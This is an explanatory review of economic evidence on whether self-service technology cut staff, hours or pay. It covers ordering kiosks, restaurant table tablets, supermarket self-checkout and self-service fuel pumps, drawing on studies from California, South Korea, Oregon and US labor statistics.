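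Two other studies use mobile phone location data from Advan Research and count anyone who stays in a restaurant for more than four hours as a worker. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded in April 2026 that the law did not reduce employment. Rogelberg (2026), in *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*, reports that the pair combined the phone data with pay figures from Glassdoor and Square and menu prices from DoorDash, and found that weekly pay rose by 11% and prices by about 1.5%.

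Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can't Wait*, used the same company's data and found about 8% less staffing. He compared fast-food restaurants with full-service restaurants and shops in counties that had no minimum wage of their own. The decline began after California announced the law in September 2023, six months before the raise. Fast-food outlets inside supermarkets, airports and hotels, which the law exempts, showed no such decline, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause.

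The 8% drop in staffing doesn't necessarily mean 8% fewer jobs, because the data count only stays of more than four hours. If a manager cuts a five-hour shift to three and a half hours, that worker is no longer counted but still has a job. Pandit interprets the result mainly as shorter hours and fewer workers per shift, not immediate large-scale job losses.

In *Early Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage*, Schneider and Harknett (2024) surveyed 3,420 California fast-food workers over several years and compared them with workers at the same chains in six other western states. After the minimum wage rose to $20, hourly pay was at least $2.50 higher, weekly hours had not changed significantly, and complaints of understaffing had, if anything, become less common. But the last survey round ran from April to June 2024, too early to capture the effects of most new equipment, and a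 survey of current workers misses people whose jobs were cut.

### Did the raise bring in more kiosks?

UC Santa Cruz's *Exploring the potential impacts of California's minimum wage for fast food workers* is the only one of the California studies that looked at kiosks. Stephen Owen, an economics lecturer, and a team of students interviewed owners and managers representing more than 100 fast-food restaurants and reviewed some of their records. They report that all the Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell franchises they examined had invested in kiosks, and that some were also trying voice-ordering AI. Owen thinks restaurants would have adopted some of this technology anyway, but that higher wages sped up adoption.

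Owen and colleagues found that customers at one Taco Bell in Santa Cruz could order only at the kiosks, and the menu appeared nowhere else. Such observations can't establish that the wage law sped up automation, because the researchers didn't count kiosks before and after the law or compare California with another state. Nearly three-quarters of McDonald's restaurants in the United States already had kiosks by 2020, so their presence in California in 2024 is weak evidence that a law that had just come into force had any effect.

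Total hours at 18 McDonald's restaurants in the Central Valley fell by nearly 12%, according to UC Santa Cruz. The drop was equivalent to 62 full-time jobs, or about 20 hours a day per restaurant if a full-time job is 2,080 hours a year. At $20 an hour, kiosks would pay for themselves by saving less than a tenth of those hours. At least one owner of Burger King restaurants cut hours by more than 21% in the year to October 2024, though some locations later restored part of the cut. Without a comparison to similar restaurants not covered by the law, there is no way to tell how much of these declines the raise caused, let alone how much the kiosks contributed.

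The Berkeley and Santa Cruz teams have fair criticisms of each other's work. CalMatters' *California's $20 fast food wage yields higher prices, fewer jobs, more automation* (2026), an opinion column, notes that the Santa Cruz team criticized an earlier Berkeley paper for leaving out automation. Reich told Capital & Main that the Santa Cruz team had no control group and did not check what owners said against government data or interviews with workers. Owners who oppose a wage law also have a reason to blame it for decisions they might have made anyway.

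| Study | Evidence on staffing | Estimated change | Evidence on kiosks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues | Payroll records | About 3.5% fewer jobs after two years | None |
| Dube | Payroll records | From 1.4% fewer jobs to 1.7% more | None |
| Reich and Sosinskiy | Phone locations | No fall in employment | None |
| Pandit | Phone locations | About 8% less staffing on site | None |
| Schneider and Harknett | Survey of workers | No significant change in weekly hours | None |
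| UC Santa Cruz | Interviews and company records | About 12% to 21% fewer hours at some franchises | Visits and interviews, with no count before the law |

Even if Clemens and colleagues are right about job losses, automation need not be the cause. Owen and colleagues describe how two companies that run Pizza Hut restaurants in California announced in December 2023 that they would eliminate all their delivery drivers and use drivers from services such as DoorDash and Uber Eats instead. In Northeastern Global News' *What happened after the fast-food pay raise in California?* (2026), the economist Mindy Marks said that employers were outsourcing drive-through staff or charging customers more.

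Higher prices can also reduce employment, whether or not a restaurant has kiosks, because it needs fewer cooks if customers buy fewer meals. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that restaurant prices in four Californian metropolitan areas rose 3.3% to 3.6% more than in 17 areas elsewhere. This estimate covers all restaurants, not just fast food, and is more than twice Reich and Sosinskiy's estimate for fast-food menus.

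The raise could also have made kiosks spread faster without reducing employment, if restaurants moved cashiers to other tasks or sold more food. Dube's estimates are compatible with this, and Clemens and colleagues' estimates are compatible with no additional kiosks. Pandit acknowledges that his phone data can't distinguish shorter hours from higher productivity or new machines.

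## Did ordering kiosks cut restaurant jobs or pay?

The California job estimates measure the effect of a wage law, regardless of how restaurants responded to it. To isolate the effect of kiosks, researchers need to know which restaurants have them and how many people each restaurant employs. Yoon (2023), in *Technology adoption and jobs*, had both for South Korea. Restaurants with kiosks employed about as many paid workers as similar restaurants without them, but they had fewer unpaid family workers and paid their part-time workers less per month.

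### Kiosks in Korean restaurants

Yoon used an annual survey by the Korea Rural Economic Institute, whose interviewers visit restaurants and ask about staff, sales and equipment. The data cover 12,224 restaurants between 2018 and 2021. Only 448 had a kiosk, but the share rose from 1.7% in 2018 to 5.5% in 2021. Most of the restaurants were small, and the average across the sample was 1.5 full-time workers, 0.5 part-time workers and 0.4 unpaid family members.

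In simplified form, Yoon estimated this equation:

number of workers = β × kiosk + restaurant type effect + area-and-year effect + other characteristics

Here β is the difference in staffing between restaurants with a kiosk and otherwise similar restaurants without one. There are 18 restaurant types, from Korean restaurants to coffee shops. The area-and-year effect accounts for local events such as a Covid-19 outbreak in Seoul. The other characteristics include sales, profit, customer numbers and deliveries. Yoon then repeated the comparison for working hours, days and pay.

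| Outcome | Average | Difference with a kiosk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers | 1.5 | +0.91 | −1.83 to +3.65 |
| Part-time workers | 0.5 | +0.33 | −0.61 to +1.27 |
| Unpaid family workers | 0.4 | −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.04 |
| Full-time monthly pay (won) | 2,182,000 | +35,000 | −77,000 to +147,000 |
| Part-time monthly pay (won) | 1,131,000 | −164,000 | −306,000 to −23,000 |

The intervals extend 2.11 of Yoon's standard errors on either side of the estimate, rather than the usual 1.96, because the standard errors account for similarities within each restaurant type and there are only 18 types.

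The gap in part-time pay was about 15%, or roughly $148 a month at the exchange rate Yoon uses. The clearest sign of displacement in the study is the fall in unpaid family labor, equal to one fewer person for every eight restaurants with a kiosk. Family members typically worked 9.4 hours a day, almost 26 days a month, so the fall amounts to about 30 hours a month per restaurant.

Yoon also describes the fall in family workers as 8.1%, which greatly understates it, since 0.125 workers is nearly a third of the average of 0.4. The 8.1% comes from a version of the equation that uses logarithms. That version includes restaurants with no family workers, and zero has no logarithm, so Yoon probably added one to every count first. If so, 8.1% is the fall in family workers plus one, and the percentage fall in family workers alone is much larger.

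### What the Korean study cannot rule out

The intervals are too wide to justify Yoon's conclusion that governments can support kiosks "without worrying about a potential loss of jobs". The data are compatible with kiosks eliminating every full-time job in an average restaurant, and also with kiosks more than tripling the number of those jobs.

A few very large restaurants probably account for much of that uncertainty, and taking logarithms reduces their influence. If Yoon did add one to each count, the logarithmic version puts the effect on an average restaurant between a loss of 0.1 and a gain of 0.7 full-time workers, and between a loss of 0.1 and a gain of 0.3 part-time workers. That part-time loss would equal a fifth of the average restaurant's part-time staff. The study makes massive job losses look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out losses large enough to matter to a forecaster.

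The survey also didn't follow the same restaurants from year to year, so Yoon could compare restaurants with and without kiosks but couldn't check how staffing changed after a restaurant bought one. Restaurants with kiosks had 2.7 times the sales and three times as many visiting customers as those without. The equation adjusts for these differences but not for anything the interviewers didn't ask about. For example, owners who watch costs closely might both buy kiosks and pay part-timers less.

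Yoon checked the result in two ways. He first matched restaurants with kiosks to similar ones without, and found an even larger gap in part-time pay, although only 222 of the matched restaurants had part-time workers. He then picked 448 restaurants at random, treated them as the ones with kiosks, and repeated this 10,000 times. Fewer than 1% of these runs produced a pay gap as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But randomly chosen restaurants don't share whatever distinguishes real kiosk buyers, so this second check provides little evidence about whether kiosks caused the gap.

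Some of the adjustments may distort the estimate. Suppose a kiosk attracts 10% more customers and the owner hires another cook as a result. Yoon's equation compares that restaurant with others that have the same sales, so the hiring doesn't count as an effect of the kiosk. Adjusting for sales removes much of the productivity effect and leaves something closer to the displacement effect, which would make the lack of job losses more striking.

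Adjusting for profit can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Sales minus profit equals costs, so the equation compares restaurants with about the same total costs. If an owner uses a kiosk to cut the wage bill and keeps the savings as profit, that restaurant is compared with others whose costs are equally low for different reasons, and the savings can disappear from the estimate. It isn't clear which of these problems is larger.

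### Lower wages or fewer shifts?

The finding on part-time pay is stronger, but it is about monthly earnings, which depend on the hourly wage, the hours per shift and the number of days worked. The percentage differences in these three add up to roughly the percentage difference in monthly earnings, so Yoon's other estimates can be used to estimate the difference in the hourly wage.

| Part-time workers, difference with a kiosk | All restaurants | Matched restaurants |
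|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | −14.7% | −24.3% |
| Hours per day | +1.5% | +0.1% |
| Days per month | −6.1% | −19.8% |
| Implied hourly pay | −10.1% | −4.6% |

Most of the gap is in hourly pay among all restaurants, but in days worked among the matched ones. Both estimates for days are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study doesn't establish which breakdown is right.

Yoon attributes the gap to skill-biased technological change, the theory that new technology makes skilled workers more valuable and unskilled workers less so. That theory predicts a lower hourly wage. If part-timers instead came in less often, the kiosks may have reduced paid hours without eliminating anyone's job.

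Yoon also argues that franchises drive the results, but the estimates are not evidence that franchises behave differently from independent restaurants. Part-time pay was 13.9% lower in franchises with kiosks and 17.9% lower in independents with kiosks. The gap among independents is larger but less precisely measured, so only the franchise figure is statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level.

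Independent restaurants with kiosks paid full-time workers 4.5% more, which Yoon explains with efficiency wage theory, in which employers pay extra so that staff work harder. That result is also significant only at the 10% level. Yoon tested 22 differences across the two groups, and about two would reach that level by chance even if kiosks had no effect. The fall in unpaid family workers appears in both groups and is more convincing.

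### How self-ordering could create jobs

A restaurant that lets customers order for themselves might hire more workers as a result. *Omnichannel Service Operations with Online and Offline Self-Order Technologies* (Gao and Su, 2018) mathematically models a restaurant whose customers dislike waiting. In the model, self-ordering makes waiting less of a deterrent, which brings in more customers. Customers who still order from a cashier can benefit too.

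The simplest textbook model of a queue, with one cashier and customers arriving at random, shows how this happens:

average minutes at the counter = 60 ÷ (customers the cashier can serve per hour − customers arriving per hour)

If a cashier can serve 60 customers an hour and 50 arrive, each spends an average of six minutes waiting and ordering. If 20 of them switch to a kiosk, the other 30 spend only two minutes. Some people who used to leave because of the queue will now stay, which gives the kitchen more orders to cook.

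Gao and Su find that restaurants with high labor costs should respond to self-ordering by employing more people, even though they have the most to gain from cutting staff. A likely reason is that expensive labor had led these restaurants to keep a small staff and lose customers who wouldn't wait in line. Once each order takes less labor, serving those customers becomes worthwhile. They also recommend kiosks where customers are relatively patient and online ordering where they are not.

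Other customers do not necessarily benefit. *Omnichannel Services*, a later paper in the same journal, argues that online ordering raises revenue but interferes with walk-in customers. A customer at an empty counter may still have to wait while the kitchen makes twenty burgers ordered online.

The model's optimistic case depends on how much sales rise. Suppose a restaurant needs ten workers at a time, two of whom take orders, and kiosks let it manage with one order-taker, for a total of nine workers. If staffing grows in proportion to sales, sales have to rise by about 11% before the restaurant needs ten workers again.

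### Tablets on restaurant tables

The best-designed study of self-ordering and staffing examined tablets at an American table-service chain. Tan and Netessine (2017), in *At Your Service on the Table*, obtained records of 2.6 million checks from all 66 of the chain's restaurants in one metropolitan area. Customers could use the tablets to browse the menu, reorder alcoholic drinks, play games and pay. Waiters still took the food order and the first round of alcohol, partly because they had to check customers' ages.

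The chain installed the tablets at different times between March 2013 and March 2014, so Tan and Netessine could compare changes at restaurants that had just received them with changes at restaurants still waiting. Neither earlier sales nor earlier meal times predicted which restaurants got tablets first, and takeout orders, which didn't involve the tablets, showed no significant effect. All 66 restaurants had tablets by the last period in the data, so the cleanest comparison comes from the winter of 2013–14, which gave similar results on its own.

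In Tan and Netessine's journal version (2020), the tablets shortened meals by about 10% and raised sales per check by about 1%. The draft estimated the sales gain at 2.9%, so the estimate was sensitive to the researchers' choices. In *A Look at How Tabletop Technology Influences Table Turn*, Susskind and Curry (2019) observed diners directly at a casual dining chain and also found that those who used the tablets finished sooner.

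Together, the two effects raised sales per minute at the table by about 11%. Total sales rose by something closer to 1%, a much weaker reason to hire, because the draft found that the number of customers didn't change. A table that empties five minutes sooner adds sales only if someone is waiting for it.

Staffing did not change either. The estimated effect was 0.03 more waiters per hour, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.10. In a restaurant with five waiters on duty, that interval ranges from 1% fewer waiters to 2% more. This null result is much more informative than Yoon's because it rules out all but small changes.

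Managers kept to their usual schedules after the tablets arrived, but the restaurants may not have needed all their waiters. The chain's head office said managers may have worried that waiters would see the tablets as a threat to their jobs. Tan and Netessine thought the managers were wasting money. They calculated that the chain could cut the number of waiters by 23% and also increase sales, because waiters with slightly more tables tend to sell more. The data end within months of most installations, too soon to show whether managers later made the cuts.

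Restaurants that started with few waiters added about 2%, and those that started with many cut about 1.5%. Tan and Netessine attribute this to the tablets, but restaurants with unusually high or low staffing often move back toward the average even without them. The study has no wage data, but customers tipped about the same percentage as before, so tips per check probably rose slightly along with sales.

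A kiosk could affect jobs more than these tablets did because it also takes food orders. Still, if kiosks increased sales by only 1%, the ten-worker restaurant in the example above would be left with nine workers.

### The productivity surge in American restaurants

American restaurants as a whole have become much more productive, though not necessarily because of kiosks. *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* (Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues, 2025) measures the industry's inflation-adjusted sales per employee. This figure barely changed between 1992 and 2019. It fell by more than 20% at the start of the pandemic, then rose to about 15% above its pre-pandemic level and stayed there. Compared with 2015–2019, restaurants were selling about 20% more with 5% more employees, who worked slightly shorter weeks.

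At the old level of productivity, restaurants would have needed about 14% more workers than they had to make those sales. That gap doesn't measure lost jobs, because restaurants might have sold less if each order had still taken as much labor.

To find the cause of the industry's productivity surge, Goolsbee and colleagues used mobile phone and card-payment data from more than 100,000 fast-food restaurants, cafeterias and coffee shops. They identified workers by the length of their stays, as the California phone studies did. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of customers who stayed ten minutes or less rose from about half to more than 60%. Productivity rose most in restaurants where this share rose most. If the relationship is causal, shorter visits account for a productivity gain of about 11%, which is most of the surge.

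Takeout and delivery are the most likely explanation for the short visits. These customers don't need a table, and they clean up after themselves at home, which is another way customers do work that restaurants used to do. The University of Chicago's *How your take-out order is boosting fast-food productivity* mentions kiosks as one possible contributor, but the study has no data on which restaurants had them.

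The timing is also evidence against kiosks as the cause of the industry's productivity gains. McDonald's installed most of its American kiosks between 2017 and 2019, while the industry's productivity stayed flat. Productivity then jumped during the pandemic, when many dining rooms were closed.

The pattern also appeared at Starbucks and Chick-fil-A, which used kiosks little or not at all. Goolsbee and colleagues calculated how much productivity the change in visit lengths would explain at each large chain. The figure was 22% at McDonald's, 22% at Starbucks and 14% at Chick-fil-A.

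Phone apps are a better candidate than kiosks for explaining the faster service, since they also let customers order for themselves and their use surged at the right time. In an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *Fast-er food*, Syverson said the data do not show exactly what restaurants did to serve people faster, but he mentioned apps, pickup shelves and additional drive-through lanes. He expects higher productivity to be good for restaurant workers' pay, because the two usually rise together and wages in the industry grew quickly after the pandemic. But he had no wage data for individual restaurants to test this.

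### Jobs, hours and sales up to 2026

Limited-service restaurants, where customers usually pay before eating, had more jobs in 2024 than before the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Accommodation and Food Services* lists 5.43 million in 2019 and 5.71 million in 2024, a rise of about 5%. The Bureau's index for these restaurants rose another 0.3% in 2025.

The Bureau's *Output per Worker for Accommodation and Food Services* shows that each limited-service worker produced about 7% more in 2024 than in 2019. Combined with the growth in jobs, this implies that sales, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 13%, faster than jobs did. All of the gain in output per worker came in 2020 and 2021. Output per worker then slipped by 0.4% over the next three years, even though chains such as Shake Shack were installing kiosks. Any labor savings from those kiosks were too small or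 too local to show up in the industry's figures.

Restaurants and bars of all kinds used about 16.4 billion hours of labor in 2025, the same as in 2023, according to the Bureau's *Hours Worked for Accommodation and Food Services*. In 2024, hours fell 0.4% while restaurants' output rose 1.6%, according to the Bureau's *Real Sectoral Output for Accommodation and Food Services*. These totals don't separate the effect of kiosks from those of takeout, apps or better scheduling.

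The latest monthly figures are weaker. The National Restaurant Association's *Total restaurant industry jobs* (2026) reports that quick-service and fast-casual restaurants had 67,000 more jobs, or 2%, in October 2026 than in February 2020. In 2024 the gain was nearly 150,000. Coffee and snack shops had 28% more jobs than before the pandemic, and full-service restaurants had 3% fewer. Across the whole industry, employment fell in five of the six months to November. The association blames weaker demand for staff and a shortage of applicants.

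These figures can be used to support either side, but they don't show whether kiosks affected jobs, because McDonald's is one chain among many and employment could have followed the same path without kiosks. Limited-service restaurants added about 207,000 jobs between 2017 and 2019, while McDonald's was installing kiosks quickly, which could suggest that kiosks did no harm. Employment growth also slowed to 4.0% in those two years, from 6.9% in the previous two, which could suggest that kiosks slowed hiring.

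### What companies say

Companies that use kiosks generally say the machines created work. Meyersohn reported that kiosks had made kitchens busier because customers ordered more food at a kiosk than from a cashier. Shake Shack's chief executive, Robert Lynch, told investors that a kiosk always offers the customer a milkshake or fries, while a cashier facing a queue of 40 people may not. He said kiosks moved staff from the till to the kitchen and dining area.

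Chains have a reason to publicly deny cutting jobs. But Lynch was speaking on an earnings call, where investors would probably have welcomed lower labor costs, so his account deserves a little more weight than a press release. It is also plausible, since extra food needs extra cooking. However, sales per check rose by about 1% in the tablet study, which suggests that the additional work could be small.

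RJ Hottovy, an analyst at the data company Placer.ai, gave Meyersohn a different explanation. He said mobile and delivery orders had made restaurants more complicated to run and often absorbed the labor that kiosks saved. If so, a restaurant's staff could grow even while kiosks saved labor, and its manager could truthfully say that nobody had lost a job.

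## Did self-checkout and self-service fuel pumps reduce staff?

The clearest evidence that self-service saves labor comes from American fuel stations. At a full-service station, an attendant fills the tank, takes the money and often checks the oil. At a self-service station, drivers fill their own tanks and pay someone in a booth or shop. A Los Angeles station tried this in 1947, but only about 1% of stations had self-service pumps in 1969. The share rose from 8% in 1972 to 38% in 1977 and 80% in 1992, according to census tables that Basker and colleagues compiled. They write that the rise ended in 1997, but their table has no self-service figure for that year.

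### A quarter fewer attendants

Basker and colleagues used the reports that individual stations filed with the US Census Bureau in 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. Their sample covers about 109,000 stations, roughly a third of all those operating in each census year. Stations reported how many people they employed and how many gallons they sold at each kind of pump. They didn't report how many employees were attendants rather than mechanics or shop assistants, so the researchers had to infer it. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

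station employment = fixed staff + a × full-service gallons + b × self-service gallons + other characteristics

In the preferred estimate, which compares each station with itself over time, selling the same amount of fuel took 23% less labor with self-service than with full service. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year would need four attendants with full service and three with self-service.

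The saving is about 0.12 workers per pump. The paper's conclusion gives 0.4, but that is roughly the number of workers still needed per self-service pump. Other versions of the equation give savings from 17% to just over half, so "a quarter" is a rough central estimate.

Stations still needed three of the four attendants when drivers pumped their own fuel, partly because someone had to take the money. The earliest plan for card readers at the pump that Basker and colleagues found dates from 1983, and in 1993 even Mobil, the leading installer, had them in fewer than a quarter of its stations. The data end before card readers became common, so they can't show how much labor the readers saved.

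State bans on self-service help rule out other explanations for the decline in attendants. New Jersey banned it in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, partly to protect jobs, according to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*. Between 1979 and 1992, the share of American fuel station workers who described themselves as attendants fell from about 46% to 27%, while in New Jersey and Oregon it rose from 43% to 60%. Drivers in those two states were buying the same new cars as everyone else, so changes in cars can't account for the whole national decline, though the sample for the two states is small.

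Higher minimum wages were associated with faster adoption of self-service pumps. When each station is compared with itself over time, a 10% higher minimum wage raised the self-service share of its pumps by about five percentage points. McDonald's kiosks showed no such pattern. The fuel station estimate relies on wage differences in only a few states, however, because 43 to 48 states used the federal minimum in each census year.

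### More jobs at fuel stations

Employment at places that sold fuel rose 28%, from about 721,000 people in 1977 to 922,000 in 1997, even though the number of locations fell by 16%. The average location went from fewer than five workers to more than seven.

Stations grew, stayed open longer, closed their repair shops and began selling groceries. In the sample, 73% of self-service stations had a convenience store, compared with 22% of full-service stations. Repair shops were at 4% of self-service stations and 56% of full-service stations. Basker and colleagues think self-service itself encouraged this change. If so, a labor-saving technology created other work in the same business.

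That is plausible, since a worker who no longer has to go out to the cars can run a shop. But stations might have added shops anyway, and some of the new jobs probably replaced jobs at other shops that sold milk and cigarettes. The new jobs also didn't help any mechanic or attendant who couldn't get work behind the counter. By May 2017, 65% of fuel station employees were cashiers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

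### How unpaid work inflates productivity

Suppose the station with four attendants converts to self-service, keeps three and still sells 700,000 gallons. Sales per attendant rise by a third, from 175,000 gallons to about 233,000, even though drivers now do the fourth attendant's work.

Basker and colleagues counted each self-service gallon as 77% of a gallon to remove the part of the output that they attribute to customers. At stations without shops or repair bays, uncorrected productivity was 7.5% too high in 1977 and 20% too high in 1992. The gap grew because more of the fuel went through self-service pumps, so customers' unpaid work added about 12.5 percentage points to measured productivity over those fifteen years.

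The correction may remove some real gains from reduced idle time, because the average pump was in use for only about two to two and a half hours a day. The researchers assume that customers arrive at a steady rate and leave idle time out of their model, so they can't separate these gains from work that merely moved to drivers.

### Cheaper fuel in rural Oregon

If self-service saves labor, competition should pass some of the saving on to drivers. In January 2018, Oregon began allowing self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, compared prices in those counties with prices in the rest of the state and found that the change lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon. The data came from daily reports to GasBuddy, a phone app, from 2016 to 2019, according to Melo's summary for the Cato Institute. For a household with three drivers,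 the saving is about $90 a year.

Basker and colleagues' estimate of the labor saving is about the right size. At the average wage of a fuel station worker, it comes to 1.8 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars, or a little over 3 cents in 2018 dollars. *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012), from the Oregon Office of Economic Analysis, put the cost of Oregon's self-service ban at 3 to 5 cents a gallon by modeling the state's stations on those in neighboring Washington. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement makes the estimate more credible.

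In the East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023), a representative of the motoring organization AAA disagreed, saying that research showed the ban was not a significant factor in the price of fuel. The dispute may be partly about what counts as "significant". A few cents a gallon is easy to miss among the other causes of price differences between states, but it is still enough to pay for a good deal of an attendant's time.

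Oregon extended self-service fueling to the whole state in 2023. KERO's *All of Oregon can now pump their own gas* reports that stations in the 16 most populous counties can make at most half of their pumps self-service and must charge the same price at both kinds. Because these stations must keep an attendant for the other pumps, they save less labor than if they could convert them all.

A union, UFCW Local 555, wants to reverse the change because it removes jobs. But many of those jobs were vacant. Oregon had 596 vacancies for attendants in 2022, up from 200 in 2017, and employers called 93% of them difficult to fill, according to Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024). Melo measured only prices, not how many attendant jobs were lost. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) covers New Jersey, which still has attendants.

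### Self-checkout in 20 Korean shops

There is much less evidence on self-checkout. *From Human Cashiers to Machine* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used daily records from 20 shops of a South Korean office-supply chain between January 2021 and May 2023. Three shops installed self-checkout, in January 2022, October 2022 and February 2023, and the study compared changes in those three with changes in the other 17.

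| Outcome at staffed tills | Estimated change with self-checkout |
|---|---|
| Transactions | −15.9% |
| Average purchase | +7.4% |
| Cashiers serving customers that day | −4.1% |
| Transactions per cashier | −9.9% |

Customers with small purchases seem to have moved to the machines, leaving fewer but larger purchases for the cashiers. The number of cashiers fell by 4%, much less than their transactions did. The average shop had 2.62 cashiers a day, so this meant one fewer cashier on about one day in nine. A team of two or three people is hard to cut by a sixth, and somebody may have had to help at the machines. The number of cashiers fell more in quiet periods (5.7%) than at peak times (2.9%).

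The data count everyone who served a customer that day, however briefly, so the study could miss a substantial loss of paid hours.

Self-checkout may not have caused the fall in cashiers that Kim and colleagues found. The fall disappeared when they used one-to-one matching to select more similar shops for comparison, and it was about 3% with two to four matches each. The paper is also inconsistent, because it reports a statistically significant fall in cashiers but elsewhere calls staffing stable and concludes that the machines support workers rather than replace them.

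Only three shops in the analysis adopted self-checkout. The roughly 13,000 daily observations make the margins of error look small, but if a cashier at one of those three shops quit for an unrelated reason, the effect could show up in hundreds of observations. The shift in transactions is large and appears in every version of the analysis, but the 4% fall in cashiers is weak evidence that self-checkout cut staff. It is even weaker evidence that self-checkout had no such effect.

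### A supermarket chain that limited its machines

Andrews, in *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, found no visible loss of jobs from self-checkout in American supermarkets. In official figures from 1990 to 2012, employment fell in 2000–2004 and 2008–2010, around the time of recessions, and then recovered. Labor costs per unit of output also kept rising. Like the restaurant figures, these totals can't show whether supermarkets would have hired more people without the machines.

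The interviews are more informative. Andrews spoke to 15 managers at seven stores of a unionized chain in the Northeast, and to the president of the local union. They mostly described limits on the use of self-checkout. The union contract prohibited the chain from removing workers from the payroll because of the machines. Head office didn't want more than about 17% of a store's sales to go through the machines, partly to preserve personal service. Stores kept one employee watching every four machines, to help customers and deter theft.

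Such an arrangement can save little labor. If a hypothetical store needs 100 cashier-hours a day to ring up all its sales, moving 17% of sales to self-checkout saves about 17 of those hours. But if the store is open for 16 hours and always has an attendant at the machines, the attendant uses 16 of the hours saved, leaving a saving of only one. If half of the work moved and one attendant could still manage, the saving would be 34 hours. The effect of self-checkout on staff depends heavily on the share of sales that goes through it, and this chain kept that share low.

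Some managers said they hadn't reduced hours at all, and one said he would gladly hire twenty more cashiers the next day. Another, whom Andrews calls Barry, said head office had told managers to save labor by not replacing everyone who left, rather than by cutting hours when the machines arrived. If a cashier who worked twenty hours a week quit, the store could drop those hours while the other cashiers kept theirs. In Barry's words, "that twenty hours was eliminated but it didn't hurt anybody."

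This is one manager's account, but it is credible because he had little reason to volunteer it to a researcher asking about job losses. It also fits Andrews's other findings. High turnover let the chain reduce paid hours without breaking its contract, stopping hiring, or dismissing anyone because of self-checkout.

### How many cashiers are there now?

American employers had about 3.09 million cashiers in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The table compares this with the Bureau's 2017 figures and those in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The last column comes from a separate household survey, published in FRED's *Employed full time*.

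| Year | All cashiers | Full-time cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3.38 million | 1.43 million |
| 2007 | 3.55 million | 1.46 million |
| 2011 | 3.31 million | 1.34 million |
| 2017 | 3.56 million | 1.36 million |
| 2025 | 3.09 million | 1.01 million |

In 2017, three decades after the first self-checkout machines, there were more cashiers than in 2002. Over the next eight years, the number of cashiers fell by 13%, and the number working full time fell by 26%. If the two surveys are comparable, about three-quarters of the lost jobs were full-time, so paid hours probably fell faster than the number of cashiers.

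The fall in cashier jobs coincides with the spread of self-checkout, whose share of American grocery transactions roughly doubled after 2018. But it also coincides with the growth of online shopping, which needs no cashiers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics names both as reasons it expects the number of cashiers to keep falling. Shop closures also reduce the number of cashiers, whether or not the shops had self-checkout. Growing sales can hide the labor that self-checkout saves, because busier shops need more cashiers.

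The breakdown by industry doesn't clearly show that self-checkout reduced cashier jobs. Food and drink shops had roughly 6% fewer cashiers in 2025 than in 2017, while general merchandise stores had almost 30% fewer. (The 2025 figures are approximate because the Bureau publishes rounded percentages.) But in the survey by Schneider and Harknett, self-checkout was more common in grocery stores than in department and general merchandise stores. If the machines were the main cause, one would expect grocery stores to have lost a larger share of their cashiers. Online shopping may explain the difference, since general merchandise is easier to buy online than fresh food. However, large chains that sell both have also installed many machines, so the comparison doesn't rule out self-checkout as a cause.

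The count also misses changes in what cashiers do. The Bureau's description of the job includes overseeing self-checkout stands, so an employee who moves from running a till to watching machines can still count as a cashier. It also doesn't show whether the remaining staff can keep up, though Schneider and Harknett link self-checkout to understaffing.

### Why pumps saved more labor than tills

Self-service had a larger effect on fuel stations mainly because drivers took over most of the work. Outside the places with bans, about 70% of pumps in the census data were self-service, while only about 16% of transactions in the Korean shops moved away from cashiers. Taken at face value, the Korean figures imply that each of these transactions saved about a quarter of the labor a cashier would usually spend on it, which is close to the saving at the pumps. The similarity may well be a coincidence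 because the Korean estimate is so weak, but it raises the question of why so many more sales could move to self-service at fuel stations.

Fuel is a uniform product, and the pump measures how much the customer takes, so a driver can leave without paying but can't understate the amount. Stores pay someone to watch self-checkout because it relies on shoppers to identify their items correctly. One of Andrews's managers described how a customer could weigh shrimp as bananas.

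Shopping also produces more exceptions. Andrews cites a 2006 industry study in which customers needed help a third of the times they used self-checkout. Items fail to scan, receipt printers run out of paper, and alcohol requires an age check. Some goods are awkward, and a study described by the University of Illinois College of ACES found that shoppers preferred to take fresh produce, flowers and bulky dog food to a cashier. A store that sells those things has to keep some staffed tills open.

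Drivers also had a better reason to switch than grocery shoppers, who usually pay the same prices whether or not they scan their own items. Full service cost about 7% more than self-service in 1982, when two oil shocks had made fuel expensive, and Basker and colleagues think this helped drivers accept the new pumps. The extra charge was roughly three to six times the estimated labor savings from converting a pump, so drivers may have saved more by pumping their own fuel than the attendant's labor had cost.

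Finally, the attendant's other duties were disappearing at the same time. Attendants used to check oil, belts and tires while the tank filled, which brought in extra sales and gave drivers a reason to want full service. By the 1980s, cars needed oil changes less often, and new models had warning lights that showed when a check was due. By contrast, stores with self-checkout still need cashiers to handle returns, answer questions and verify ages.

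## Where did the work go?

Restaurant companies say they mostly gave other work to the staff whose time the kiosks freed up. Outsiders can rarely check this because chains don't usually publish how many hours staff spend on each task.

### Kitchens, trays and pickup shelves

Fortune (2016) reported that McDonald's planned to add table service along with kiosks at all 14,000 of its US restaurants. If carrying each order to a table takes 45 seconds, 40 orders an hour take up half of one worker's time.

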